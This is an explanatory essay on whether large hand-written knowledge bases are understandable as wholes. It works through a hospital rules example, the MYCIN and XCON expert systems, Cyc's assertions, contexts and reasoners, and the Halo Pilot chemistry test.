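# Large explicit knowledge bases and whether readable parts make a readable whole

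## The question, and four ways to test whether a system is readable

An explicit knowledge base is a store of separate statements about a subject, written so that a program can draw conclusions from them and a person can read them one at a time. Search engines, hospitals and benefit offices rely on them. Some are very large. Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, contains tens of millions of statements. Interest in explicit knowledge bases has continued despite the rise of language models. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argued that a trustworthy general AI will need explicit knowledge alongside a language model, partly because people can inspect that knowledge.

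People can inspect the statements in a large knowledge base, but they may not understand the system that millions of statements make up. To understand it, they would have to be able to predict what it will conclude, find out why it went wrong, check it and repair it.

### Five rules and a medicine store

Suppose a hospital keeps its rules about people and doors in a program, and five offices have each contributed one line:

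1. Anyone who reads aloud to patients is a volunteer. (The ward office.)
2. Every volunteer is a member of staff. (The insurance office, whose accident policy covers only staff.)
3. Every member of staff has a badge. (The personnel office.)
4. Anyone with a badge may open every door on the ward. (The security office.)
5. The door of the medicine store is on the ward. (The buildings office.)

Each line is an *assertion*, a single statement such as a fact, a rule or a link with a number on it. The five lines together are a *knowledge base*, a store of assertions that a program uses to answer questions or make decisions. The *inference engine* is the program that combines assertions to derive conclusions. For example, if readers are volunteers and volunteers are staff, then readers are staff. Readers therefore get badges under the personnel rule and may open every door on the ward under the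 security rule. According to the buildings office, the medicine store is behind one of those doors. So anyone who reads aloud to patients may open the medicine store, including the class of nine-year-olds who come in to read on Fridays.

No office wrote that conclusion, and none would have agreed to it. It is an *entailment*, meaning that it follows logically from the assertions, whether or not anyone wrote it down or expected it. By the definition in Brachman and Levesque's textbook *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2004), assertions entail a sentence if it is true in every world where all the assertions are true. In their example, a patient is allergic to one medication, and anyone allergic to that medication is also allergic to a second. The program should then rule out the second, although nobody entered that fact about the patient. People build knowledge bases to get useful conclusions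 like this one, and the same mechanism produces the children's access to the medicine store.

The same conclusion would follow if "X17" replaced "volunteer" throughout, because the English words are only labels for human readers. Researchers disagree about how much these labels mislead those readers.

Of the five lines, only the buildings office's would fit a *knowledge graph* as it stands. A knowledge graph is a knowledge base made of triples, each linking a subject to an object by a named relation, as in "medicine-store door, *is on*, ward". *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), an introduction for newcomers to the field, describes the nodes as entities of interest and the edges as relations between them. To express a statement about *every* volunteer, the graph also needs rules or an *ontology*, a set of classes and relations defined so that a program can work out which classes fall under which.

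### Readable parts and readable wholes

*Local readability* means that a person can understand each assertion on its own. The hospital's rules are locally readable, and so are the samples from Cyc that Lenat (1995) gave: a person has to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. *Global readability* means that people can predict, debug, audit and correct the behaviour of the whole system.

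The distinction goes back to Lipton (2016), who objected in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that machine learning researchers called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant, and who distinguished several meanings of the word. A model is *simulatable* if a person can consider the whole model at once, which in practice means working through every calculation from the input in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. Lipton's remaining notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, which a hand-written knowledge base doesn't have. Lipton concluded that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy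 list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Billa et al. (2026) still sort models by that division in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) repeats the point that a model can have so many simple rules that nobody can work out its decision by thought alone.

Local readability is decomposability applied to assertions. Global readability is deliberately looser than simulatability. Nobody can run a million rules in their head, so every large knowledge base would fail Lipton's strict standard, leaving nothing to investigate. It seems fairer to ask what people can do with the help of search tools and checking programs. Lipton left some room for a looser standard too. A decision tree can be enormous while the path from its root to any one answer stays short, so Lipton suggested that simulatability might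 come in two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to reach a single answer. Similarly, a knowledge base might be far too big to read even though each answer depends on only five lines.

(Machine-learning researchers often use "local" differently, for the explanation of a single prediction. In that vocabulary both of Lipton's notions count as global: *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) files simulatability under understanding the whole model at once and decomposability under understanding it module by module.)

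Experiments on very small rule sets give some idea of how well people can read several clear parts together. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues wrote rules about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge. In the experiment on length, the rule sets had two, five or ten lines. Participants had to predict a recommendation, verify one, or decide whether changing one observation would change the verdict. Each extra line added about a second to their response time, and each newly defined concept added about six. The what-if questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than the predictions, and people got more of them wrong.

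Participants took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when the researchers gave a recurring condition its own name and line than when they left it inside longer lines. Splitting complicated statements into short ones is the standard way to keep each assertion readable, but here it made the whole set harder to use. The evidence is limited. Longer rule sets did not measurably reduce accuracy, and ten lines is far fewer than the ten million a large knowledge base might contain. But the analysis included only the 367 of 900 recruits who had passed the practice questions, so an unselected group might well have done worse.

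Smart homes are an example from outside the laboratory. Owners write rules of the form "if this happens, do that". *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes one rule that unlocks the door when the owner comes near and another that turns off the security camera when the door unlocks. Together they stop the recording every time the owner comes home. The researchers surveyed 447 smart-home users and found that their ability to spot problematic combinations varied considerably. When asked to write down how a home should behave, so that a tool could check the rules against it, over 90% succeeded in some scenarios and nobody did in others. Participants also did not always mind the combinations that such tools flag. Whether an interaction is an error depends on what somebody wanted, which the rules may not record.

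### The four tests

Four tests turn global readability into something that people can check, case by case.

1. *Predicting an answer before the system gives it.* Someone who reads all five hospital rules with the Friday class in mind can probably see the problem coming. Someone who knows only the personnel and security rules cannot. Researchers have no standard protocol for measuring this, as *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) observes; its own survey used multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output.

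2. *Tracing a wrong answer to its cause.* A *trace* is the record of the assertions and steps that led to one conclusion. The hospital's trace is short and in plain English, and it still leaves open which line to blame, because every office can defend its own. To pass, people have to get from the trace to the assertion that ought to change.

3. *Checking the whole for errors.* Here people look for mistakes before any wrong answer turns up. A program that searched the five rules for contradictions would find none, since no line forbids children to open the medicine store. Where a contradiction does exist, the damage can spread without limit: Brachman and Levesque point out that a contradictory knowledge base entails every sentence whatever, because no possible world makes all of it true. Practical systems therefore often have to reason less completely than logic allows.

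4. *Correcting one error without causing others.* If the hospital deletes the insurance office's rule, the children can no longer open the medicine store and every volunteer loses accident cover. If it exempts the medicine store from the security rule, the children can still open every other door on the ward. People pass this test when they can make a change and know what else it will alter.

### Why size matters

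All of this is manageable with five rules. But reading a knowledge base of 30 million assertions, which is within the range that Lenat and Marcus give for Cyc, would take 300 million seconds at ten seconds per assertion. That is about 83,000 hours, or about 42 working years of 2,000 hours each.

Ten seconds is optimistic. For *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023), trained annotators judged the names of 10,000 entities, taking about a minute per name. At that pace, one reader would need 250 years. Using three readers per item, as that project did, would bring the total to 750 years of work. An organisation with a few hundred staff could still finish the reading in a few years.

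Checking how assertions interact takes much longer than reading each one. A knowledge base with $n$ assertions has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or about 450 trillion for 30 million assertions. At ten seconds a pair, checking them would take some 625 million working years. If the knowledge base doubles in size, the time needed to read it also doubles, but the number of pairs roughly quadruples.

The pair count is a rough measure of the reviewer's work. It overstates the work because most pairs are unrelated (peanut butter has no bearing on hospital badges), and a program can pick out the ones that share a term. But it also leaves out conclusions that need more than two assertions. The hospital's conclusion needed five together, so a reviewer who checked only pairs would never have found it. There are about $2 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose five assertions out of 30 million.

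Lenat and Marcus write that a single step of reasoning from Cyc's assertions could produce tens of billions of new ones, and a few more steps could produce trillions of trillions. They also concede that a long chain of logical steps can lead to an error when each step is only usually true. If each step holds 99% of the time and the exceptions are independent, a chain of a hundred steps holds about 37% of the time, even though a reader who checked the rules one by one would have good reason to approve each one.

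In practice, people check samples. Triples that programs extract from text are still usually validated by human review, according to *TripleGrader* (2026). Reviewers' time is the main expense, and *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes sampling designs that reduce it by having reviewers check several triples from the same cluster, up to a fixed number. A good sample gives a good estimate of the error rate but does not locate the errors. A knowledge base of 30 million assertions that is 99% accurate contains 300,000 wrong ones, and any program that reads the graph may encounter them.

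### The hope and the doubt

The hope is that people can inspect every step of a system's reasoning. Lenat and Marcus hold that even long arguments can be trustworthy and interpretable, since the full line of reasoning is always available and people can document the source of each piece of knowledge in it. Brachman and Levesque illustrate the benefit with a toy program that wrongly calls the sky yellow. Changing one fact corrects every routine that uses colours.

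Readable lines may not make a readable system, because the difficulty may lie in how the lines interact. In the hospital example, no line is false. The number of combinations also grows far faster than anyone's capacity to read them. A trace helps once somebody has noticed a wrong answer, but nobody has yet asked for most of the answers a large system could give.

Both could be right, because a knowledge base might easily pass the tracing test but fail at prediction and checking. So it makes sense to score the four tests separately.

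The large systems also differ in kind, so the tests apply to them differently. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for clinical records, is logical, so a conclusion either follows from its definitions or does not. Medical diagnostic networks are probabilistic, so many numbers may each shift an answer slightly, and no short chain of steps explains it. Wikidata is written by many volunteers, and the person who could explain what an entry meant may have left. In a government benefit system, the law determines whether an answer is correct, so an answer the programmers intended can still be unlawful. Software codebases are procedural. Their lines are instructions, and what one line does can depend on what the machine ran before it.

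## The first rule-based expert systems: MYCIN and XCON

Expert systems were among the first explicit knowledge bases built for practical work. These programs apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow task, usually in the form of if–then rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used hundreds of rules to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used from 1980 to configure its computers, had more than ten thousand rules by 1988. MYCIN better illustrates what a reader can learn from the rules, and XCON what happens when the rules multiply and keep changing.

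### Backward chaining, "why" and "how"

MYCIN worked by *backward chaining*. The inference engine started from a question, found the rules whose conclusions were relevant to it, and turned each condition of those rules into a further question. It continued until it reached a question only the doctor could answer.

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a critique that first appeared in 1983, gives a consultation about a patient with meningitis. The main question is which organism is responsible. Rule 543 bears on it: if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is some evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria. The engine therefore needs to know about the steroids, and it works backwards:

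1. Under rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received steroids. So is the patient immunosuppressed?
2. Under rule 343, a patient who is not a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection) is definitely not immunosuppressed. So is the patient a compromised host?
3. MYCIN puts that question to the doctor.

When MYCIN asks a question, the doctor can type "why" instead of answering. In Clancey's example, MYCIN then prints rule 343, the rule that uses the answer. Each further "why" moves up the chain of rules towards the goal, first to rule 395 and then to rule 543, which MYCIN prints with the conditions that already hold. The doctor finally answers no, so MYCIN concludes that the patient has not received steroids, and rule 543 fails. The doctor can then ask *how* MYCIN reached that conclusion, and it moves back down the chain towards the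 evidence, printing rule 395 and the question that led to it. Both commands show the rules that the engine actually used.

This trace is useful because anyone who reads it can see that a doctor who answered no without thinking of the patient's prescriptions would also have ruled out steroids with complete certainty. Doctors also wanted such explanations. *Explanation as a Topic*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, reports a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for a clinical advice program.

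### What the rules left out

Clancey found the limits of these explanations while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. GUIDON could show students a rule, but not why the rule was correct or why MYCIN tried it when it did.

One of Clancey's examples is a one-line rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients less than 8 years old. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and people don't want black teeth, but none of this reasoning was in the knowledge base. If a child has an infection that could be fatal and tetracycline might cure it, a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can decide to accept discoloured teeth. Someone who has only the rule cannot tell whether it prevents a cosmetic problem or a lethal one. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, gives the age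 as seven, and a reader cannot tell from the rule which figure is right.

Other rules had the same gap. Wallis and Shortliffe point to one that recommends combining carbenicillin with a second type of antibiotic but omits the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other. More generally, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that such systems often don't specify the limits of their knowledge.

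Even careful authors would have had trouble justifying their rules. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Justifications also have no natural stopping point, since a full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the chemistry of bonding. By 1993 Clancey was claiming less for such justifications. The *Notes* describes them in its abstract as design rationales, which help a later maintainer understand why somebody wrote a rule but don't prove it correct.

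Clancey also found that MYCIN's strategy depended partly on the order of the conditions within a rule, although in logic the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference. Rule 535 applies if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The rule states all five conditions in the same way, but they serve different purposes. The first three steer the search from the general diagnosis to the particular one, much as a doctor would. The age condition is there to keep MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, not as medical evidence, and it works only because it comes before the condition about alcohol.

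The order of the rules also mattered, although nobody had chosen it. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If a student wanted to know why MYCIN asked about alcohol before steroids, the reason could be that someone had entered rule 535 before rule 543.

Readers could easily miss how much knowledge they were supplying themselves. Clancey notes that the knowledge base never includes the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium, but a doctor reading the rules would hardly notice the omission.

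### Why uncertain rules depend on each other

Most of MYCIN's medical rules gave their conclusions a *certainty factor*, a number for the strength of the evidence. According to Clancey, the factor in a causal rule generally combined how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider that diagnosis when choosing treatment. A reader cannot tell from a factor of 0.4, for example, how much each contributed.

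Heckerman and Horvitz described a deeper problem in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1986). They argued that uncertain rules are modular in their syntax, because people can add or delete each one separately, but rarely in their meaning, because what a rule should contribute usually depends on the others.

Some rules don't have this problem. In the hospital example, every member of staff has a badge. Once the program establishes that someone is on the staff, it can conclude that they have a badge, regardless of how it established that fact or what else is true. A second proof that the same person has a badge adds nothing.

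Two of MYCIN's own rules show the difference. One takes a low white blood cell count as evidence for *E. coli*, with a factor of 0.75. Rule 543 takes steroids as evidence for *E. coli*, with a factor of 0.4. MYCIN combined two supporting factors $x$ and $y$ by the formula $x + y(1 - x)$, so a patient with both gets

$$0.75 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.75) = 0.85.$$

But on Clancey's account both rules depend on the same intermediate fact, that a weakened immune system lets bacteria already in the body cause an infection. If the blood count has already shown that the immune system is weak, the steroids add little evidence, and 0.85 is too high. Lowering the 0.4 would not fix this, because 0.4 may be right for a patient with no blood count. The error comes from the overlap between the rules, and neither rule mentions a weakened immune system.

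A knowledge base could contain a separate rule for every combination of evidence, but ten findings, each present or absent, have 1,024 combinations. In *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, Heckerman and Horvitz concluded that rules cannot naturally or efficiently express some of the dependencies involved. Noisy-OR networks were a later answer. They give each possible cause of a finding its own independent chance of producing it.

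### XCON and its maintenance

XCON had less trouble with uncertainty, since a cable either fits or it doesn't. DEC let customers choose freely among hundreds of components, so most orders were one of a kind, and some lacked essential parts or combined incompatible ones. John McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon University, began XCON in December 1978 under the name R1. He recounts in *The Formative Years* that DEC's own attempts to automate configuring orders with conventional programs had failed. XCON added whatever an order lacked and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together.

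XCON reasoned forwards from the order. On each cycle the inference engine found the rules whose conditions matched the configuration so far, applied one of them, and started again, typically for about a thousand steps. If two rules matched and one was a special case of the other, the engine applied the more specific one. This makes exceptions easy to write, but it also means that a new rule can stop an old one from applying even though nobody has changed the old one.

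The early rule counts come from McDermott. Those for 1980 to 1983 come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a history that draws on a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant and McDermott. A later figure comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), and the last comes from the University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System*, a course text that cites a 1989 article by Barker and O'Connor.

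| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| End of 1980 | about 850 | KubeDojo |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

XCON's rule count clearly grew, though the sources may not all have counted rules in the same way. Part of the growth came from new products and part from exceptions. The 250-rule prototype could already configure simple orders, but McDermott found that special situations needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

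The Auckland text prints one rule in full, in English translation. The rule decides whether a certain disk drive can go into a cabinet, and it has 14 conditions. According to the comments printed beside them, at least six control when the rule applies. For example, one keeps the rule from applying until XCON has placed all the disks of another type, and two check that the rule's work has not already been done. This is Clancey's problem again, in a different system. Anyone editing the rule has to know which conditions describe disks and which control when the rule applies.

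Soloway and colleagues report that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. Wright (1993) gives a DEC estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and adds that the upkeep was expensive.

It also took trained people. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside DEC, describes a maintenance group made up mostly of engineers with no background in AI. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over a system of about 1,000 rules. When DEC added a related program for its sales staff, the XCON group had no time to maintain it, so other employees had to learn the work. DEC then set up a training programme with 14 weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship.

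By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and began rewriting XCON in it.

### The record in use

Defenders of both systems can reply that they worked. In a postscript to the critique, Clancey says that MYCIN was influential because it performed well, and that its uniform rules let the team build and test it quickly when little was known about such systems. Writing the knowledge down also made it possible to find gaps, such as the missing reason for the tetracycline rule, which nobody could have criticized if the rule had existed only in a doctor's habits.

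XCON is the stronger case because DEC depended on it, whereas MYCIN remained a research system. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. DEC's own estimate was about $40 million, according to the Auckland text. Even if the savings are exaggerated, DEC kept thousands of changing rules in daily use for years, which would have been impossible if people had lost all ability to repair them.

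### How MYCIN and XCON do on the four tests

The evidence on whether people could predict these systems' answers is indirect and not encouraging. McDermott, who had written XCON's first rules, guessed in spring 1979 that the program had about half the knowledge it needed, but it had about a third. DEC's specialists found it hard to list exceptions in advance, though KubeDojo reports that they recognised them when they saw a faulty layout. To predict MYCIN's answer, a doctor would have had to work out which rules would apply and then combine their certainty factors.

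Both systems made errors easy to trace, up to a point. In XCON's formal trial in late 1979, reviewers could separate mistakes in the rules from mistakes in the component descriptions and send each kind to the person responsible. All the mistakes were easy to fix. MYCIN's "how" command showed which rules led to a conclusion. It was less help in deciding whether a rule was wrong, because the system didn't include the reasons for its rules. When two rules counted the same evidence twice, there was no single faulty rule to find.

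DEC checked XCON by having six experts examine its configurations for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. This was a serious test of the configurations, but it could not reveal errors in rules that none of the 50 orders used. At the accuracy that Middlesex University reports, between 1,600 and 4,000 of every 80,000 orders would have something wrong. MYCIN had few enough rules to read through, but a reader could not have checked the tetracycline age limit or the certainty factors from the rules alone.

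**Correcting errors safely.** MYCIN does badly. The meaning of one term, "significance", had drifted until it covered both evidence of infection and uncontaminated cultures. Clancey observes that such vagueness did no harm to the answers but made the rules hard to understand and modify. When his group reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what the clauses were for. XCON partly passes. In 1979 McDermott found it straightforward to add knowledge, because each new rule specified the situations in which it applied. Eight years and several thousand rules later, DEC's staff were still making corrections, but each change had become difficult enough that the company was paying for a rewrite.

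## Cyc: forty years of hand-written common sense

XCON's thousands of rules were all about computers. Doug Lenat thought such narrowness made expert systems brittle, and for decades he told a story about one that diagnosed a rusty car with measles because of its reddish spots. Cyc was his attempt to give programs common sense to fall back on. The team began in 1984 by encoding encyclopedia articles, but soon concluded that it should instead write down what the articles leave out because every reader already knows it.

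Cyc spent its first ten years at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and in 1995 it became a company, Cycorp. The early plans were optimistic. The team expected to encode 30,000 articles in about 150 person-years, after which Cyc would learn the rest by reading. It never reached that point. Liu, in *Cyc*, a critical history published in 2025, gathered the figures that Lenat and Cycorp gave out over the years:

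| Date | Assertions | Effort or cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 person-years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | $60 million (by 2002) |
| 2015 | 15 million | no figure |
| 2021 | over 25 million | no figure |
| 2022 | about 30 million | 2,000 person-years, $200 million |

At 2,000 hours a year, 2,000 person-years is 4 million hours, or about eight minutes per assertion, including all the programming. Lenat's team had once estimated 80 minutes for a single rule, including debugging. Software tools did some of the work, and many assertions were probably much simpler than the rules in the early estimate. But eight minutes is still not long if, as Lenat and Marcus write, people checked every assertion by hand to decide whether it was generally true, how general to make it and where it belonged.

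### Exceptions and contexts

Cyc started out with something close to today's knowledge graphs. That format could not express much of what people say to each other, for example that one government hopes another believes a threat. By the late 1980s the team had moved to *CycL*, a logical language that allows statements about every member of a class, and statements about other statements. In logical notation, "people love their children" becomes

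$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big((\text{is-a}(x,\text{Person}) \wedge \text{parent}(x,y)) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y)\big),$$

or "for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y". Cyc can translate CycL into stilted but passable English, so people can read most assertions without learning the logic.

Cycorp's ontologists, who wrote the assertions, found them by asking what writers take for granted. In one of Lenat and Marcus's examples, someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet. Readers know whose head it is because horses have heads and barns don't. The ontologist then generalised this as far as seemed safe, to "animals have heads".

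The Cyc team would have needed about a hundred million statements to record separately that moose are not mice, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, the team imported the biological classification and added one general rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. Nobody could read through all the consequences of this short rule.

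Almost every assertion in Cyc is only *true by default*, which means it holds unless there is an exception. Teachers usually have sedentary jobs, for example, but gym teachers don't. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each possible answer and uses further rules to choose between them. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc prefers the more specific argument and answers that Fred speaks Basque. As in XCON, adding a more specific assertion can reverse an earlier answer.

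Cyc also divides its assertions among contexts called *microtheories*. One might cover the year 2023, another the *Star Wars* films. A query for Jedi can return several names in the *Star Wars* context and none in the real-world context. In ordinary logic, every sentence can be derived from a contradiction. Two microtheories can contradict each other without this happening, because each has to be consistent only within itself.

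When an ontologist enters an assertion that appears to contradict an existing one, a tool brings up the older assertion. Lenat and Marcus welcome these clashes because they prompt the ontologist to work out the context in which each assertion applies and move it there. The tool helps with checking, and XCON's maintainers could have benefited from something similar. The risk is that an ontologist who can't tell which of two assertions is wrong could keep both by putting them in separate contexts.

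Contexts also make each assertion harder to interpret alone. Lenat and Marcus count about 10,000 named contexts, which inherit assertions from more general ones. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, whom Liu quotes, examined a research version of Cyc in 2010 and found that some contexts were 50 levels down the hierarchy and that even a trained ontologist could easily need several minutes to choose the right one. "People love their children" is clear as a sentence, but to know what Cyc will do with it, a reader must also know its exceptions and the contexts in which it applies.

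### From a question to an answer

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc would handle a simple question. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling?

The example uses six assertions. People love their children, and a daughter is one of a person's children. Anyone who sees an event knows who did it and what they did. A first step is a significant accomplishment. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, and when something makes you happy, you smile. The inference engine starts by assuming that the person is *not* smiling, and then combines assertions until it reaches a contradiction. In condensed form:

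1. Daughters are children and people love their children, so this person loves this daughter.
2. The person sees the event, and so knows that the daughter is walking.
3. The daughter has never walked before, so this is a first step, which is a significant accomplishment.
4. Someone the person loves has accomplished something significant, and the person knows it, so the person is happy.
5. Happy people smile, so the person is smiling, which contradicts the starting assumption.

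The engine rejects the assumption and answers yes. If the user asks why, Cyc gives the chain of steps.

None of the six assertions, as Lenat and Marcus word them in English, connects never having walked before with taking a first step. Most readers will make that connection without noticing, much as doctors reading MYCIN's rules supplied the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The program can't, so somebody has to write the connection down, either as another assertion or in the logical form of one of the six.

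Missing assertions can also let a bad conclusion through. Liu retells a case in which Cyc concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. The knowledge base included the fact that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly its shape. In another case, Cyc was developing scenarios for a terrorist attack on the Hoover Dam and proposed a thousand dolphins, trained by al-Qaeda and carrying explosives. These anecdotes come from press reports and don't show how often Cyc went wrong, but they suggest that its developers could recognise a strange conclusion much more easily than predict one.

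### Over 1,100 reasoners and a time limit

Finding the right combination of assertions is easy when there are only six, but with tens of millions, the engine could spend almost all its time on combinations that lead nowhere. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic*, Wolfram (2023) believes that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem.

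Cycorp's solution was to separate what Cyc contains from how it reasons. People write assertions in CycL, which is expressive but very slow to reason with. Cyc also stores the same knowledge in other formats, each suited to a specialised reasoner. One reasoner handles relations that chain together, such as physical location. A general program might have to follow dozens of links, from city to state to country and beyond, to establish that Austin is in the Milky Way. The specialised reasoner works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. Others apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 specialised reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023.

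When a question comes in, the most efficient reasoner that can make progress on it does so, and then all the reasoners can work on what remains. This continues until Cyc has an answer or runs out of its allotted time. Cyc interrupts reasoners that take longer than they estimated and skips those whose estimates are too long.

For many years Cyc's last resort was a general theorem prover, which in principle could work on anything written in CycL. In a footnote, Lenat admits that over a million queries in a row had called on it and timed out, and that this had gone on for decades. The team quietly turned it off around 2013, and Lenat says the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

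This was a sensible engineering decision, but it makes Cyc harder to understand by reading its assertions, because its answers also depend on how it searches. If the assertions entail a conclusion that no specialised reasoner reaches in time, Cyc doesn't give it. A user who gets no answer can't tell whether the knowledge is missing or the search was too short.

Default-true assertions make this worse, because an incomplete search can then produce a wrong answer instead of no answer. Suppose Cyc finds the argument that Fred speaks Spanish but runs out of time before it finds the one about Vitoria. It would answer "Spanish", and every line of the trace would be correct. The trace would contain only the arguments Cyc found, so an auditor couldn't tell from it that a better one existed.

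The search settings can vary from one query to the next. Liu reports that users could adjust more than 150 of them, including the time limit and the maximum number of steps, although by 2007 Cycorp had found six combinations that handled almost all its test queries. To predict an answer, a person would need to know the relevant assertions, the reasoners that apply to them and the settings.

Some of the expertise also ends up outside the assertions. When Cyc gets the right answers too slowly, the team shows its chain of reasoning to human experts and asks how they avoid such a cumbersome route. The result is often a new reasoner with its own notation. The trace is useful here because it lets people who have never seen the program's code help improve it. But someone who later audits the CycL also has to trust that the new reasoner and its private copy of the knowledge agree with the CycL.

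### Hundred-step arguments

Lenat and Marcus claim that a full trace makes long arguments auditable, and they write that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps within seconds. Cycorp has long sold Cyc on the basis that its reasoning can be audited. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described a system that selected patients for clinical studies and was supposed to give a clear chain of reasoning for each choice. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) says that machine learning, unlike Cyc, can't explain its results.

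Even when every step of a long argument is recorded, its reliability still depends on how often each step holds. If each step holds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ steps hold with probability $p^n$. For a hundred steps at 99%, this gives the 37% mentioned earlier. At 95% per step, a chain is more likely than not to contain an exception after only 14 steps. For a hundred-step chain to hold 90% of the time, each step would have to hold about 99.9% of the time. An ontologist probably couldn't tell whether a statement like "when something makes you happy, you smile" holds 99% or 99.9% of the time.

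The calculation is simplified, and some of what it leaves out favours Cyc. Many steps in a long argument have no exceptions, such as arithmetic or the step from daughters to children. The conclusion may also be true even if a step fails, since the parent may be smiling about something else, and Cyc may have found a second argument. The weakest assumption is that the exceptions are independent. The hundred-step chain would hold 99% of the time if all the exceptions fell in the same cases, and would never hold if no two did.

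Cyc's assertions don't come with probabilities, so an auditor can't settle this from the trace. According to Liu, the team had used numerical certainty factors, as MYCIN did, but removed them before 1989. That may have been wise, given the trouble with MYCIN's numbers, but someone who reads an argument of a hundred plausible lines now has no good way to judge how far to trust its conclusion.

Checking the conclusion against the world is a better test, and a trace can help. Lenat and Marcus describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, on statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. Many of the links were noise. For each one, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it, for example from a mutation through a protein and a series of reactions to early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually implied something else that researchers could look up,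 such as slightly raised vitamin D levels in the same patients. The intermediate steps were useful because people could test them rather than accept the argument just because each line sounded right.

### The Halo Pilot

The best public test of Cyc's explanations took place in the early 2000s. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to know whether knowledge bases could support a science tutor. In the *Halo Pilot*, three teams had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. One was from Cycorp, one from the software company Ontoprise, and one was led by the research institute SRI International.

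Vulcan then sealed the systems and released an exam of 100 new questions, modelled on those that American school students take for university credit. The teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their own formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations hadn't added or dropped information. Understanding English was therefore not part of the test. Three chemistry professors graded each of 168 parts twice, once for whether the answer was correct and once for how well the system explained it. Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, an account by the SRI team, give the overall results:

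| Team | Correctness | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

These scores are better than they look. SRI's was equivalent to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, which is slightly above the average student's score and enough for credit at many universities.

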